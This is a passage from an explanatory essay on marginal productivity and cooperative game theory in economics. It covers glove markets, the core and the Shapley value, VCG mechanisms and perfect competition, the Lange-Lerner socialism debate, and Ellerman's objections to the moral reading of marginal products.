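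According to Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, individuals in a finite economy nearly always have some influence over prices. The glove market with one surplus item is an exception with only three people. Another, with ten, shows how a small economy can avoid a kink even when production is inflexible. Suppose one worker with one machine makes 1, and two workers with one machine make 1.4. Six workers and four machine owners do best by running two machines each way:

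| | Machines with one worker | Machines with two workers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Without one worker | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Without one owner | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |

Each worker's marginal contribution is 0.4 and each owner's is 0.6, and these add up to 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The payments are stable because an owner and one worker together receive 1, and an owner and two workers receive 1.4, which is exactly what each group can make. When someone leaves, the others change how they staff the machines, so no worker or machine stands idle. *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* states that, in general, fixed proportions determine the prices of all factors only when there are at least as many ways of producing as there are factors. The glove market doesn't meet this condition, because it has two factors but only one way to combine them.

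Economists model a large economy as a *continuum*, in which each person is a negligible fraction of the population. Hammond notes that no individual can then influence prices. Full appropriation is the typical result, but Makowski and Ostroy (2013), in *Competitive Appropriation with Special Reference to Know-how*, caution that it is not automatic. A continuum with equal amounts of left and right gloves is an exception because it still has a kink. Makowski and Ostroy also discuss teams whose members do different, indivisible tasks. Within one team, the members' marginal products add up to far more than the team makes. But with enough people of each type, employers compete for members and members choose among employers, so everyone can receive what they add to the whole economy. Someone who runs a team earns what they would as an employee plus the value of their know-how.

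### Profits and incentives

Under perfect competition, a firm's profit measures its contribution. Its revenue equals the full value of its output to its customers, and its costs equal what its workers and materials could have produced elsewhere. Zero profit therefore means that the economy would be no worse off without the firm. If competition is imperfect, a firm that takes prices as given can earn zero profit and still be valuable. Makowski and Ostroy mention Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. If a sole producer with constant returns priced its cameras at cost, it would make no profit, but buyers might lose a great deal if it closed.

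Full appropriation matters for choices made before trading. Suppose an entrepreneur can launch only one of two products. The first would raise the economy's total by 10, but the entrepreneur could capture only 4 of that. The second would raise it by 6, and the entrepreneur could capture 5. The entrepreneur launches the second, although the first would add more to the total. Under full appropriation, they would earn 10 from the first or 6 from the second, and so would launch the first.

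Makowski and Ostroy (1995), in *Appropriation and Efficiency*, found that even with full appropriation, such choices can be inefficient if different people's innovations depend on one another. If a camera and film are each worthless without the other, neither inventor gains by starting alone, as in the earlier project that needed two people.

The distinction between prices that guide resources and payments that reward contributions also bears on an old dispute about socialism. In the 1930s and 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed that a planning board announce prices and instruct managers to act as if they could not influence them. Makowski and Ostroy agree that the outcome would be efficient if the managers obeyed, even where a manager had monopoly power. But a manager whose income does not depend on the factory's contribution has little reason to obey, or to tell the board the truth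 about costs. Friedrich Hayek's best-known criticism of such plans stressed the difficulty of gathering scattered information. Makowski and Ostroy think this criticism missed the stronger objection, which concerns incentives, because Lange and Lerner meant their prices to solve the information problem.

Perfect competition solves the problem of honest reporting without a subsidy. Makowski and Ostroy (1987), in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms and perfect competition*, proved that the perfectly competitive mechanism is the only one in the VCG family that balances the budget and that everyone joins willingly. The reasoning is short when money is freely transferable. Every mechanism in the family pays participant i the amount M_i plus a lump sum that i's own report cannot change. If i might turn out to add nothing, the lump sum cannot be negative, or i would sometimes refuse to take part. In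 a market with a stable division, the M_i already add up to at least v(N). The budget therefore balances only if every lump sum is zero and the M_i add up exactly, which is the no-surplus condition. (Makowski and Ostroy acknowledge that lump sums can balance the budget in a few special markets without perfect competition.)

In *Efficient Incentive Compatible Economies Are Perfectly Competitive*, Makowski, Ostroy and Segal (1999) extended this line of work to exchange economies with finitely many traders. They concluded that an economy must be perfectly competitive if it achieves efficient outcomes and gives everyone a reason to be honest.

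In the economy with 100 workers and 100 owners, an organiser who paid everyone M_i would need a subsidy of only 0.25% of output. If the organiser paid everyone 0.5 instead, nobody would fall short of their marginal contribution by more than about 0.0013, so participants would have little to gain by manipulating the result. In the market with equal numbers of left and right gloves, paying everyone M_i would require a subsidy as large as the output.

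### Where the core and the Shapley value agree

In a small group, the Shapley value can be unstable because it counts what people would add to coalitions with an unusual mix of members. In a large population, most coalitions that form by random arrival have about the same mix as the whole population. Take a market with twice as many left gloves as right gloves. The only stable division gives each right-glove owner 1 and left-glove owners nothing. The Shapley value pays each right-glove owner 0.67 if there is one of them, 0.73 if there are two, 0.77 if there are three and about 0.98 if there are a hundred. A right-glove owner who arrives very early may find no spare left glove, but in a large population, almost all of them arrive when there are already plenty.

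Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, proved a general version for populations in which no individual can significantly influence the outcome. Under suitable assumptions, the core consists of a single division, the Shapley value. Their two main assumptions are superadditivity and *homogeneity of degree 1*. The latter is constant returns applied to populations, so a coalition with the same mix of people as another but twice the size makes twice as much.

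The result is easy to understand when worth changes smoothly with the mix of people. Suppose the members of a huge population arrive in random order. The crowd that has arrived when a given person joins is almost certainly a smaller copy of the whole population. With constant returns, a person adds the same amount to a smaller copy as to the whole, so their average contribution equals their marginal contribution to the whole population. By Euler's theorem, these contributions add up to exactly v(N). Since a stable division can't pay anyone more than their marginal contribution, no other division can be stable.

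Each condition matters. With increasing returns, the payments don't add up however large the population is. If 100 people make 100² = 10,000, the last one adds 10,000 − 99² = 199, so paying everyone that amount would take 19,900, almost twice the output. A game with equal numbers of left and right gloves is superadditive and has constant returns, but it isn't smooth. Because of the kink where the numbers are equal, the core contains every price from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value is only its midpoint.

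Hammond adds that Aumann and Shapley, and later Aumann alone, also used the value to characterise competitive market outcomes. In a suitable large economy, then, finding the prices that would clear the market, what no group could improve on, or what people contribute on average leads to the same answer. Because the three approaches agree there, the payments are a much better forecast than in a small group, where the approaches can conflict.

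### Is it what people deserve?

Clark thought the theory had moral force because, if labour and capital both receive their marginal products, each person gets what they themselves produce. Milton Friedman later stated the ethical principle behind market incomes as "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces."

In a small group, this reading of M_i fails because the same value can count toward several people's contributions. George Bernard Shaw raised a related difficulty when he wrote that it is impossible to find out how much each person has produced. On the field where successive workers add 10, 8 and 6, each of the three earns 6, although the first added 10 and the average output is 8. Defenders of the theory reply that the three are interchangeable, so no particular worker added the 10.

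Perfect competition removes the double counting, since contributions then add up to output. But a person's contribution still depends on how many others offer the same thing, and it is hard to believe that what the person deserves depends on that too. With 101 left gloves and 100 right gloves, left-glove owners earn nothing and right-glove owners earn 1 each. If two left-glove owners leave, the remaining 99 earn 1 each and the right-glove owners earn nothing, although nobody's glove or effort has changed. In the economy with 100 workers and 100 machines, the arrival of another 100 workers would cut the wage for the same day's work from about 0.50 to 0.35.

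Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, objects to Clark's reading even under perfect competition, partly because labour does not make its marginal product by itself. A worker in a tractor factory cannot make a tractor without steel and rubber. Economists avoid this problem by imagining that the factory switches to a slightly more labour-intensive method and uses the same amount of everything else. Ellerman instead counts the other inputs that a growing firm would use up. With 100 workers and 100 machines, the cheapest way to produce one more unit is to add one worker and one machine. The worker's *vectorial marginal product* is therefore one unit of output minus the use of one machine. If a machine costs 0.5, this is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is also the ordinary marginal product of labour. The two calculations agree, but Ellerman's does not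 suggest that labour produced half a unit without using other inputs.

Ellerman's main argument concerns responsibility. A burglar's tools help to cause a burglary, but a court holds only the burglar responsible. Wieser, who had legal training, accepted this point and wrote that, morally, only the labourer could receive credit for a product. Ellerman concludes that the people who work in an enterprise, including its managers, should jointly own what it produces and owe the cost of the inputs it uses. At present, one legal party usually owns the product and owes these costs, and the employees receive their wages whether or not anything comes of their work. That party need not own the factory. After Chrysler bought a car-body plant in Detroit in 1953, it leased the plant to Packard, which ran the plant and owned its output.

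Many economists would reply that the theory makes no moral claim. *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution* treats it as a description of equilibrium, in which supply and demand determine wages, and firms hire until the last unit of labour adds no more than it costs. Ellerman quotes Frank Knight as insisting that "produce" here means what "cause" means in science. This is a good defence of the theory, but it leaves Clark's argument unsupported, since many things that cause an outcome deserve no reward for it.

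Marginal contributions also matter under Ellerman's alternative. If 200 people jointly own what they produce, they still have to decide how to divide it. Some of them may do better by leaving to start another enterprise, and no stable division can pay any member i more than M_i.

The incentive argument for full appropriation doesn't depend on claims about desert. If each person is paid M_i, someone who raises the total by a dollar earns a dollar more. But this supports only the differences in pay that depend on what people do. If everyone also paid a fixed tax of 0.1, they would have the same reason to raise the total, as long as they still wanted to take part. The argument therefore can't show that anyone is entitled to the full amount.

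Marginal contributions also depend on who owns what. When a machine owner leaves the economy of 100 workers and 100 machines, output falls by 0.501 if the owner takes the machine, but does not fall if the machine stays. The owner's marginal contribution is positive only because the law allows the owner to withdraw the machine, so the size of that contribution cannot justify the law. Socialists could therefore accept the theory of marginal productivity and still argue that the public should own the machines. According to *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, Soviet planners after Stalin used marginal productivity to price factors of production.
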